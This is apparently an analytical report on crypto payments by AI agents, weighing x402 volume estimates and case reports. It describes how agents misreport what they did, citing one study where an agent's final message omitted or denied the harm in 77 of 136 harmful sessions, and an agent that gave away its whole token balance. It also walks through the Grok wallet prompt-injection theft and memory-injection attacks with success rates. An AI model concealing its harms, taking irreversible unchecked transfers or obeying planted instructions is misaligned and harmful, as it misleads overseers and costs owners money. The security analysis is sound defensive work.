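An agent's card bills are private, but its x402 payments are on a public blockchain, so anyone can add them up. In October 2026 the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis published its Geography of Crypto Report 2026. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, the report counted more than 138 million x402 payments since May 2025 on Base, the blockchain network linked to Coinbase. The headline of wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* attributes all 138 million to AI agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, which covers an earlier Chainalysis analysis, calls the first 100 million "agentic transactions".

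The Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* points out that its total of more than 138 million counts payments, not users or dollars. More than 87% of the payments were between 0.01 and 10 cents. It is also unclear how many of them were made by agents.

### What a settlement records

A settlement does not show whether an agent or a script made the payment, or whether the payer and recipient are the same person. The shipping agent, for example, pays one cent for each web page. If its developer replaced the language model with a short script that bought the same page every ten minutes, the blockchain would record the same payer, recipient and amount. The record would also look the same if she owned the recipient's address and was only moving her own money around.

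Settlements are also very cheap to produce. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so an owner can send five dollars to her own second wallet in 500 one-cent payments, move the money back and start again. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the network fees for 136.7 million settlements totaled about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $142,996.

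Public indexes rank x402 services by the number of completed payments, and promoters of some tokens cite payment volume, so both have a reason to inflate these figures. On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each settlement, and the number of daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000. Ling and colleagues do not attribute the whole fall to the fee, because some of the largest operators were winding down in the same month.

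### Following the money on Base

Ling and colleagues examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Transactions carry no x402 label, so they counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorization and were submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. They needed both conditions because signed authorizations alone would have given a total of $772.1 million, and counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted one would have given $42.3 billion. They found 136,708,672 settlements worth $44.1 million. Nearly four-fifths of the settlements took place in November and December 2025.

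Ling and colleagues then identified the payer as the address that had signed the authorization, and checked that the USDC had left that address. They did not use the sender listed on the blockchain because that is the facilitator, which submits the transaction.

One operator can own thousands of addresses, so they grouped wallets that probably belonged to the same operator. They put wallets in one group if the same address had funded them and had funded almost no others. The second condition keeps a large exchange's customers from being grouped together. They also linked batches of addresses that shared a pattern of characters too unlikely to be chance.

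Investigators of fake trading usually look for identical amounts and machine-like timing, but a real agent buying at a fixed price produces both. Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on whether money ever left the group. This gave them three categories:

| Category | Share of 136.7 million settlements | Value | Share of $44.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an address pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
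| Internal: payer and recipient are in one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the recipient is outside any group they could link to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

The denominator matters here. Fictitious payments are about a fifth of the count but more than half of the money.

Three wallets made nearly all the self-payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group belonged to an operator called lnpay. One funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the funder. The payments count as internal rather than fictitious because the other $6,917 left the group.

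Ling and colleagues make no claim about lnpay's intentions. Payments of this kind could reflect real sales if a company manages wallets for its customers, but they would still not be payments between independent parties on the blockchain. Some of the grouping could also be wrong. If every group classed as internal on only one kind of evidence were independent, fictitious and internal payments together would make up 72.38% of payments by number instead of 84.98%.

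At most, $20.3 million moved between independent buyers and sellers. That figure includes every payment not proved fictitious, even the internal ones. A low estimate, less than a hundredth as large, is $187,861. It counts only payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalog from payers with no detected link to them. The true amount could be lower still, because a seller may have paid itself through wallets that nobody has linked. Including payments from unlinked payers to services outside the catalog would raise the estimate.

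Neither figure estimates spending by agents, because a person trying out a service with a script also counts as an independent buyer. Ling and colleagues measured how much each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means the same rate at every hour. The median was 0.79 for payers of catalog services and 0.08 for payers in the fictitious category. The most believable customers therefore keep roughly human hours, perhaps because people start the jobs, whether or not an agent then carries them out. A self-funding agent that worked day and night would look more like the payers in the fictitious category.

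The catalog also gives an idea of what an agent might earn by selling through x402. In June 2026 it had 25,163 offers on Base, but they led to only 811 recipient addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96, compared with the roughly $3 a day that the shipping agent needed.

### Guessing which payers are agents

Hodge, writing for TRM Labs in September 2026, tried to separate agents from other buyers. He started with 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million, made on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten distinct buyers.

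This left $25.62 million of likely commerce, or 49% of the total. Ling and colleagues found by a different method that 46% of the value on Base was not provably fictitious, so both results suggest discounting about half the money. Hodge's screens probably missed some internal payments, though, since the 337 lnpay wallets would count as 337 separate buyers.

He then applied two tests to the payers. Under the permissive test, a payer counted as a possible agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. These payers accounted for 7.5% of the screened commerce, or about $1.9 million. The strict test also required that the pattern continue for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of agents or have paid more than one seller. That reduced the share to 0.6%, or about $154,000.

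Hodge estimates agent volume at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. This fits the strict test's total of $154,000 over 16 months, or about $9,600 a month. The permissive share would average about $120,000 a month.

The true figure could lie outside this range. The tests assume that an agent tries different services at different prices, while a script pays the same price repeatedly. But the shipping agent pays one cent every time, so it fails even the permissive test. Hodge acknowledges that many of today's agents may serve a single purpose, as this one does, and that his tests would classify them as scripts.

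An agent whose only x402 purchase was $5 of hosting each month would fail the tests too, because its average payment is more than a dollar, even though agents that pay for their own servers matter most here. A script that bought data from several sellers at varying prices for months would wrongly pass as an agent.

Even so, the amounts are small compared with what it costs to run agents. MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run, so running one agent continuously for a month costs about $730. At that rate, $5,000 to $11,000 a month would keep roughly 7 to 15 agents running if all of it went to the model rather than servers. The permissive share would support about 165. Ling and colleagues' $20.3 million would have kept about 3,000 agents running over their 280 days if all of it had gone to the same model.

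These figures show how little running time the recorded payments could have bought. They can't be used to estimate how many agents exist, because most developers probably pay their model bills in other ways. The payments also don't show whether an agent earns enough to break even, since the money in its wallet may have come from its owner.

Chainalysis regards refilled wallets as a sign of lasting use. Of the wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025, 70.6% received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. Chainalysis included only wallets that had made payments on at least two days, which skews the sample toward regular users. A refill would count toward self-funding if it came from a customer, but not if it came from the wallet's owner. The lnpay wallets also received a lot of new money, but almost all of it came from other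 lnpay wallets.

The median time between funding a wallet and its first payment has also fallen, from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes this to mean that people now set up wallets for particular tasks. That seems plausible, but a person running a script might do the same.

### Registered agents and active ones

The registry in Hodge's strict test is ERC-8004, a standard that launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can use it to list an agent on a blockchain, with a file describing the agent's services, and other users can rate the agent. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. "Web4" is their term for an internet in which agents take part in the economy independently.

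Most registrations seem to have no working agent behind them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked about 173,000 registrations made by 13 May on three networks. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one live service address, which works out at about 12,000 in total. Even a live address proves only that a server responds. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half the identities, and 53% of identities did not link to any file. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites a second study of the registry that reached a similar conclusion.

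Jin and colleagues report much more activity, but for a select group. They sampled from the roughly 5% of registered identities that offer services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to call outside tools. The sample yielded 605 wallets on three networks. Of these, 445, or 74%, counted as active, meaning they had sent at least one transaction between January and the start of August. If an identity had no separate agent wallet, the researchers used its owner's address, so some of the activity may be the owner's.

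Their measure also misses x402 purchases. They searched for transactions that the wallets had sent, but a facilitator sends an x402 payment on the payer's behalf, so a wallet used only for x402 would count as inactive. Over half of the 87,359 transactions fitted no category. The rest were mainly people or agents moving and trading tokens. Transfers of tokens or native coins made up 23% of all transactions, and trades on decentralized exchanges made up 15%.

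The ratings are poor evidence of use. Jin and colleagues treat them as a sign of activity and find 79% of them on Base, but Xiong and colleagues concluded that 90.6% of the reviewers on Base belonged to coordinated groups of fake reviewers. They estimated that faking or ruining a reputation there costs a median of $0.0027. The number of registrations is also uncertain. Xiong and colleagues counted 50,985 on Base in May, while Jin and colleagues found 40,591 there in August. The difference may be because Xiong and colleagues counted blockchain events, while Jin and colleagues used totals from the registry's public interface.

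All this weakens Hodge's strict test, since a developer can pass part of it by registering a script.

### What the buyers pay for

Hodge grouped the sellers he could identify on Base by their main activity. In late 2025 most of the money went to speculation, much of it apparently the creation of memecoins, along with a burst of payments to one AI-analysis service. A single payment contract dominated the first half of 2026, which leaves it unclear what the buyers were getting. Spending on AI and agent services returned in the middle of the year, through a service that routes agents' payments to sellers.

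Chainalysis's report covers data services, financial analysis, code checks and model calls. US wallets made 88.1% of the payments for model calls whose location Chainalysis could determine. This figure is not model calls' share of all x402 spending. Chinese wallets made 0.1% of these payments but led in security checks and automated code analysis. Chainalysis's research director, Eric Jardine, suggested in iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) that Chinese developers may be running open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, so they have less need to pay an outside provider.

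None of these sources reports spending on compute separately. Hodge's closest category, AI and agent services, also includes other products, and Jin and colleagues do not break down their x402 payments by purchase. The share of x402 spending that goes to servers and model calls is therefore unknown, and the totals can't show whether any agent bought its own compute.

### Comparing the estimates

Published totals for supposedly the same period can differ by a factor of ten or more. iProUP reported in October that x402 had handled about 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days in July. Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments worth $639,049 on Base in the 30 days ending on 3 August. Other networks are unlikely to explain the difference, since Hodge found only $52.7 million on three networks since May 2025.

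Bloomberg had already reported the $24 million figure for a 30-day period, citing x402.org. Levine checked this against blockchain data from the analytics company Allium, which showed about $3 million for the period. Excluding wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides, reduced the total to $1.6 million. The July date is also doubtful, because the 75 million payments are closer to the 64.3 million that Ling and colleagues counted on Base in November 2025 than to anything Jin and colleagues saw in July.

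Jin and colleagues count 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, which they describe as evidence of an active market. Most of these "sellers" are probably just addresses that received money, since the catalog on Base had only 811 recipient addresses in June. One customer may also account for much of the activity. Ling and colleagues traced a jump of about 395,000 payments a day in June to a single payer and recipient. If that pair was still active in July, it could have made most of the 388,051 payments a day that Jin and colleagues report on average for that month.

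Visa's *agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions, based on a study with the data company Artemis and adjusted to remove wash trades and tests that Artemis had identified. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed settlements on Base, so Visa's count must still include many payments that they would call internal. The dollar totals are closer, at $15.0 million for Visa and $12.8 million for Ling and colleagues. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of about 14 cents.

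| Source | Period and network | Filter | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, via BTC-ECHO | May 2025 to September 2026; Base | None reported | Over 138 million payments | Sells blockchain analysis |
| Levine | 30 days; network not stated | Wash trades | $1.6 million, down from about $3 million | Invests in crypto companies |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026; mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Wash trades and tests | $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions | Runs a card network and contributed to a rival protocol |
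| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026; Base | Self-payments, closed groups and, for the lower figure, linked wallets and sellers outside the catalog | $187,861 to $20.3 million between independent parties | None apparent; university researchers |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | Three screens, then two tests for agents | $25.62 million of commerce, 0.6% to 7.5% of it by agents | TRM Labs sells blockchain monitoring |
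| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to 3 August 2026; Base | Known facilitators only | $639,049 in 11.6 million payments | None apparent; university and blockchain-institute researchers |

The choice of filter explains more of the variation in the results than commercial interest does, and only Hodge's tests try to identify agents. Commercial interest does not predict the results very well. Levine has reason to want a large market but published one of the lowest monthly figures. Hodge's low estimate for agents comes with a call for better monitoring, which is TRM Labs's business.

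### What x402 records leave out

The largest omission from these records is probably ordinary bills paid by card. If a developer pays for the server and the model with her own card, those payments don't appear on a blockchain, even if they are nearly all of her agent's costs. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet don't appear there either. Visa distinguishes between agents that buy things like flights for a person, usually by card, and software that makes tiny payments to other software. The x402 figures cover only part of the second kind.

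MPP, the rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in the first few weeks after its launch in mid-March 2026. Dune's *Agentic Payments* dataset, which covers both protocols, includes only the MPP payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain. MPP also allows payments off the blockchain, which the dataset omits.

Some x402 sellers combine several purchases into one payment, so there can be more purchases than settlements, but the dollar total stays the same. Studies that count only USDC miss very little, since all but about $0.2 million of Hodge's $52.7 million total was in USDC.

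Direct transfers are harder to count. An agent can send cryptocurrency straight to a hosting company that accepts it, without x402 or a facilitator, and the transfer looks like any other customer's. Every total in the table would omit a server payment made this way. An investigator would need the developer's or the hosting company's records to find it.

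## Case reports of agents with wallets and public accounts

Case reports can supply some details that payment records omit, such as who decided on a payment and why, because the people involved often explain in public what happened. Three agents became known for large sums that reached or left their wallets. Admirers and speculators enriched Truth Terminal in 2024, and Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away by mistake in February 2026. In May 2026, a thief used a message on X to take tokens from the wallet of xAI's chatbot Grok.

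### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts jokes, memes and existential musings from its own X account. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to Helm, writing in The Information. Ayrey took a Llama model with published weights and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Anthropic's Claude Opus. He estimates the training text at perhaps 500 megabytes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview by the Collective Intelligence Project.

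Truth Terminal's account had only a few dozen followers until the summer of 2024, when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, began to follow it and chat with it, then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The gift was meant to help fund the bot's projects, including a token launch, and Ayrey confirmed that it had arrived, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. In October someone else, an anonymous developer, created a memecoin called GOAT in response to the account's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and traders bought it. About a week later, GOAT's total market value was just under $300 million, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

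The Daily Dot traced much of the publicity to a viral post that it read as claiming the AI was essentially worth $150 million. That figure was GOAT's market capitalization, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and other people owned nearly all the tokens. Another viral summary, which the blog amistrongeryet quoted, put the GOAT in the agent's wallet at about $300,000, or 0.2% of the total.

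The wallet's value then rose quickly. Blockworks put it at more than $500,000, and *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives $37.5 million for December 2024. Strangers contributed by sending the wallet new memecoins, hoping Truth Terminal would promote them. These figures are market values. A memecoin's price usually falls when a large holder sells, so Ayrey probably could not have sold the whole portfolio for that much.

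Accounts of the agent's independence differ. The introductory page of *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a discussion of the bot, calls it autonomous and describes its posts as its own independent work. But Ayrey told CIP, "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions", meaning that the model produces several possible continuations and he chooses which to develop. CIP describes the bot as having limited autonomy to post, so he may not have chosen every post. Still, Blockworks was right to call the endorsement of GOAT only an "apparently" independent choice.

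Ayrey's description is fairly credible because he had little to gain from saying that Truth Terminal, which was famous for acting alone, did not quite do so. The gift is also well documented, since both the giver and Ayrey confirmed it.

The case shows that an amusing account can attract money from people who know that a model writes it. Andreessen knew that he was giving money to a bot, and the traders were mostly hoping to sell GOAT to each other at a higher price. The case is much weaker evidence that the model planned any of this or could have done it without Ayrey, and the wallet's balance doesn't prove that the model could spend the money. Some people saw the story as an early example of an AI manipulating humans into giving it resources. That reading has some support, because the money arrived in response to text that the model had written, and Ayrey says that the model's humor persuaded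 him to act on its behalf.

### Grok's wallet and the Bankr transfer

Grok's X account publicly answers questions from anyone who asks. Grok acquired a crypto wallet through Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions when X users post instructions to its bot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that Grok's X account controlled the wallet and that staff at Bankr and xAI did not, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

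Before the theft, Grok's wallet received a Bankr club membership token that unlocked wider powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had sent the token as a gift, whereas CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it in the wallet. If the attacker did send it, Bankr let a stranger remove a safeguard from someone else's wallet by sending a token.

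On 4 May 2026 the attacker posted a Morse code message to Grok, and Bankr accepted Grok's answer as an instruction. Bankr then signed and broadcast a transfer of 3 billion DRB, a token on the Base network, to the attacker's address. The attacker did not steal a private key, and AMBCrypto notes that no smart contract failed.

Both systems had worked roughly as designed, with Grok replying to a member of the public and Bankr obeying the account that owned the wallet. The theft worked because Bankr treated words from Grok's account as the owner's instructions, when a stranger had in effect chosen them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that handle money, lists communication between agents as one of three routes for prompt injection in finance, along with data feeds and the descriptive text attached to smart contracts. The shipping agent would have the same weakness if its developer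 linked its wallet to a service that took posts as orders. A filter on the agent's incoming replies might miss a disguised request, but a rule that the service never makes payments based on public posts would stop the request however it was worded.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, and AMBCrypto gives $155,000 to $180,000. All three value the same 3 billion DRB tokens, so the estimates differ because they use different prices, between 0.005 and 0.0067 cents per token. About 80% of the funds later came back to Bankr. If that means 80% of the tokens, the remaining loss was 600 million DRB, or $30,000 to $40,000 at those prices. The transfer was irreversible, so whoever had the tokens presumably agreed to return them.

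The transfer is easy to verify on the public ledger, but the explanation of how the wallet worked comes largely from Bankr's founder, who had an interest in how people divided the blame between Bankr and Grok. Incident catalogs add little independent support. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database's record relies on two news reports, one with $150,000 in its headline and the other with $200,000.

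### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading agent with an X account and a wallet holding the memecoin LOBSTAR. OpenAI employee Nik Pash created it, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026). On 22 February 2026, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent replied that it would laugh if the uncle died, and sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR, about 5% of all LOBSTAR in existence. According to HodlFM, it then posted that it had meant to send "a beggar four dollars" but had sent its entire holdings.

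The reports value this gift at about $250,000 or about $440,000. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives the lower figure as the value at the time, and the agent also mentioned a quarter of a million dollars in its post. HodlFM gives $441,788 for the same moment, but ForkLog says the price rose soon afterwards and the tokens were worth $440,000 when it published its article.

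ForkLog's version fits the other numbers better. If 5% of the tokens were worth $250,000, the total was $5 million, whereas a value of $441,788 implies a total of about $8.8 million. HodlFM reports that the total fell to around $600,000 after the recipient sold and then rebounded to more than $8 million, so the higher figure probably comes from the rebound. The recipient got a little over $40,000, about a sixth of $250,000.

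The cause is also disputed. The more popular explanation is a misplaced decimal point. The agent supposedly meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from another program and sent 52.439 million. Sikder also reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended amount. ForkLog traces the decimal explanation to an X user called Branch, who apparently inferred it from the transfer. The Bitcoin Street Journal instead blames a crash that erased the agent's record of its balance but left its wallet files intact. After restarting, the agent reportedly mistook its whole balance for a recent purchase and gave it away.

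The crash better explains why the agent sent everything it had, as several reports say it did. An agent that mistook its savings for a small purchase would naturally send its whole balance, whereas a decimal error that made the amount 1,000 times too large would match the balance only by coincidence. The decimal explanation also fits poorly with the agent's post about four dollars, since 52,439 tokens were worth about $250 at the lower valuation. But the post may be wrong, and the cause could be confirmed only from the agent's logs.

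Nobody appears to have stopped the agent. According to ForkLog, over the next few hours it set tasks such as throwing a stone into a river or writing a poem, and paid some of the people who sent proof $500 in LOBSTAR. Many outlets covered the case, but it is poorly documented. For example, Sikder cites PANews, which cites The Block, so the three are not independent sources.

The mistake also turned out to be good publicity, since the token's total value soon passed its level on the day of the gift. People who owned LOBSTAR therefore had a financial reason to spread the story and to quote the larger number, though that doesn't mean anyone staged the mistake.

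### Rebuilding the two losses

Researchers can test a reported cause even without the original logs. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, including the Lobstar Wilde and Grok transfers. For each one they wanted two versions of the same situation. The first contained the hazard that the report blamed, such as a token amount in the wrong unit, and the second lacked only that hazard. They ran agents in both and let ordinary code, rather than a model, decide whether the harm had occurred. The quantity of interest is

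τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" means the experimenters set the condition themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. If agents lose the money in 30% of sessions with the hazard and in 1% without it, τ is 29 percentage points, which is good evidence that the hazard causes the loss.

Wang and colleagues tested five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and none repeated either transfer. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, repeated both. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make the mistakes described in these reports.

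That is probably too strong. Wang and colleagues tested each model only a few times in each situation, and they calculate that a replication with no harmful sessions is still compatible with a failure rate of 11% to 20%. Even at a much lower rate, an agent that takes requests from the public could lose everything in its wallet. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The Lobstar Wilde test also treats the incident as a mistake about units, but the cause is disputed, and if it was a crash, the researchers tested the wrong hazard.

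Newer models did worse on other incidents. Across all the replications, the five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of those without it. The rate rose to between 29% and 44% in sessions where an agent could do something drastic and nothing checked it. In the case of Grok's wallet, a better chatbot might have refused the disguised request, but Bankr would still have been taking payment orders from public replies.

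The replications are also a reason to distrust an agent's own account of a mistake. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. Lobstar Wilde did admit its mistake and said it had meant to send four dollars, but that explanation deserves little weight without a log to support it.

### False memories in wallet agents

The thief in the Grok case needed the agent to repeat an order straight away. A more patient attacker could plant something false in an agent's memory and wait for an honest user to request a payment. Patlan and colleagues tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They describe the information available to an agent at time t as

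c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

where p_t is what the user asks, d_t is data from outside, k is fixed background knowledge and h_t is the history of earlier interactions. For the shipping agent, d_t includes replies on X and h_t is its memory files. An ordinary prompt injection changes p_t or d_t. A memory injection changes h_t, so it can still affect the agent weeks after the attacker has left.

Researchers first showed that an ordinary reply on X could get an ElizaOS agent to send them a small amount of real ether. Instructing the agent to treat replies as untrusted data stopped this attack, but not a second one, in which they planted a false memory through the chat service Discord. When another user later asked for a transfer on X, the agent sent the money (this time a test currency) to the researchers' address, because ElizaOS used the same memory for all its users and platforms.

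To measure how often such attacks succeed, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark of 135 simulated multi-step tasks and 564 attacks on them. The tasks included transfers, trades and votes in organizations that run on a blockchain. They gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same malicious content either in outside data or in a retrieved memory. Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better. Attacks through outside data almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four, but planted memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model. Telling the agent to ask for confirmation before any payment helped less against planted memories than against attacks through outside data, partly because some memories included a claim that the user had already approved the action.

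The benchmark gave the model the false memory directly, whereas a real attacker would first have to plant it, so the 55.1% is not a real attacker's chance of success. Two later studies included the planting step. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored the malicious text in 98% of cases on average and acted on it in 60%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the agent product Hermes was about twice as vulnerable as another, OpenClaw, mainly because Hermes saves more of what it reads.

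False information may mislead an agent even when it never enters the agent's memory. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and travel tasks. Text giving the model new instructions hardly ever worked, but false data worked about half the time.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Agent or model | Success rate |
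|---|---|---|---|
| Patlan and colleagues | Instructions in outside data | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Near zero |
| Patlan and colleagues | A false memory, already stored | Most advanced of four models | 55.1% |
| *When Agents Remember Too Much* | A false memory that the agent must first store | Average over several agents and models | 98% stored, 60% acted on |
| *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* | Text meant to end up in memory | OpenClaw; Hermes | 34.25%; 66.67% |
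| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* | Instructions in outside data | GPT-5.2 | 0.2% |
| *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* | False data | GPT-5.2 | 49.1% |

The tasks and attacks differ too much for a meaningful comparison of 55% with 60%. The gap between orders and false information is much larger, and it appears within two of the studies, so it is more likely to be real. It also makes sense, because an order from a stranger looks out of place in a web page, and developers have trained models to ignore such orders. A false address looks like any other address, so an agent can't detect it by reading carefully and would need to check a second source.

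A small test with newer models supports the same conclusion. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model operate a wallet on a test blockchain, with one run for each of ten tasks. Six tasks contained an attack; Opus fell for one and Haiku tried to go along with three. Both models fell for a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains, which appeared in the documentation they were reading. The user wanted to use a bridge, so sending money to one looked like part of the task. A separate program that checked each transaction's effects before signing refused the deposit. Six attacks per model are too few for a reliable rate, and the models knew they were on a research system, which may have made them more careful.

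Training can also help models resist planted memories. Patlan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of these attacks, and the attacks' success rate on simple tasks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the training examples resembled the attacks in the test, so a different kind of attack might succeed more often.

Some published attacks on agents go out of date faster than others. The first ElizaOS attack, in which a stranger simply asked for money, would probably fail against most current models. Attacks that supply plausible false information have kept working for longer, and an agent that pays strangers all day has to rely on a lot of information it cannot easily check.

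### Which cases become public

Wang and colleagues collected reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 that suited their method. Of these, 72 had caused harm in real use. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. By this count, Lobstar Wilde's blunder is more typical of real harm than the Grok theft. Researchers had staged another 89 of the incidents as attacks on commercial products, and 76 of those were prompt injections. The frequency of prompt injection in research therefore doesn't show that thieves are robbing large numbers of agents this way.

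Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalog probably over-represents incidents that people write about. Researchers publish attacks that work, while the owner of an agent that loses $200 to a stranger has little reason to tell anyone and may not find out how it happened. Only 10 of the 199 incidents concerned payments or trading, and we cannot calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many agents have wallets.

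Successes are even harder to count. Truth Terminal became famous because it made money, while an agent that posts for a year to no readers does not make the news. Truth Terminal is therefore a poor guide to how other agents will do. The people who tell such stories also tend to gain from them. GOAT's owners profited when more people heard of Truth Terminal, and Andreessen's firm invests in crypto companies.

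Publicity also affects which sums get repeated. For GOAT and LOBSTAR, the most widely repeated figure was a market value much larger than the amount in the agent's wallet or the cash the recipient received. Other reported details are unreliable too. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they first collected, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. In one case, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation found human error.

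A single case can still prove that something is possible. The Grok theft showed that tokens can be stolen from a wallet even when its private key stays secret. That is true whether the tokens were worth $150,000 or $200,000, and however rare such thefts are.

Case reports are much less useful for showing that an agent acted alone, because they seldom include the agent's instructions, the earlier conversation or the drafts that a person threw away. Truth Terminal's posts and wallet made it look autonomous, and the best evidence that it was not fully autonomous came from an interview with the man who ran it.

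## Trials of agents that pay for their own servers

Truth Terminal's followers had to take Andy Ayrey's word for how much it did alone. In 2024, a group from the AI company Nous Research and the blockchain projects Teleport and Flashbots built tee_hee, an agent whose makers locked themselves out of its X account and wallet. Later projects attempted something harder, an agent that also pays for its own server. Promoters tend to use "autonomy" for both sole control of accounts and the ability to pay for a server, but an agent can have either one without the other.

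### tee_hee's locked account

The makers complained that a person had to copy Truth Terminal's text and post it by hand. Even an honest operator could not prove he had never written a post himself, because he had the password and the wallet's private key.

The wallet was easy because a program in a secure enclave created and kept its key. An X account is harder because a person opens it and knows the password. The makers therefore let the program take over existing email and X accounts through a web browser running in the enclave. The program checked that the email account had no recovery option and changed its password to one stored only in the enclave. It then changed the X password, linked X to that email account and closed every other session and connection. After that, tee_hee posted every 30 minutes using an access token.

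Right after the password change, the enclave issued a certificate containing the name of the X account and a hash, or fingerprint, of the software inside. According to Nous Research, only a program that had already taken over the account could produce this certificate. Anyone can read the published code, build it and compare its hash with the one in the certificate, though few of the account's followers will do so.

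If the fingerprints match, no developer was secretly logging in to write the posts. The developers still influenced what tee_hee wrote, since they designed the agent and set its schedule. The model ran outside the enclave. tee_hee sent its prompts to OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model companies, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run them faithfully.

The lockout was also temporary. Seven days after launch, the program printed the account's login details in a log that the makers could read, so they could take the account back or give it to another AI. This was a sensible precaution against losing the account to a bug, but it meant that the certificate was good for only a week, because after that anyone who had read the log could have posted from the account.

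During that week, tee_hee's makers could still, in their words, "pull the power plug on the single machine" that ran it, and X could suspend its account. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) credit tee_hee with "economic self-sustainability". This seems too generous, because Nous Research describes the agent sending and receiving ether but mentions neither an income nor a payment for the server.

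### Spore.fun and its token buyers

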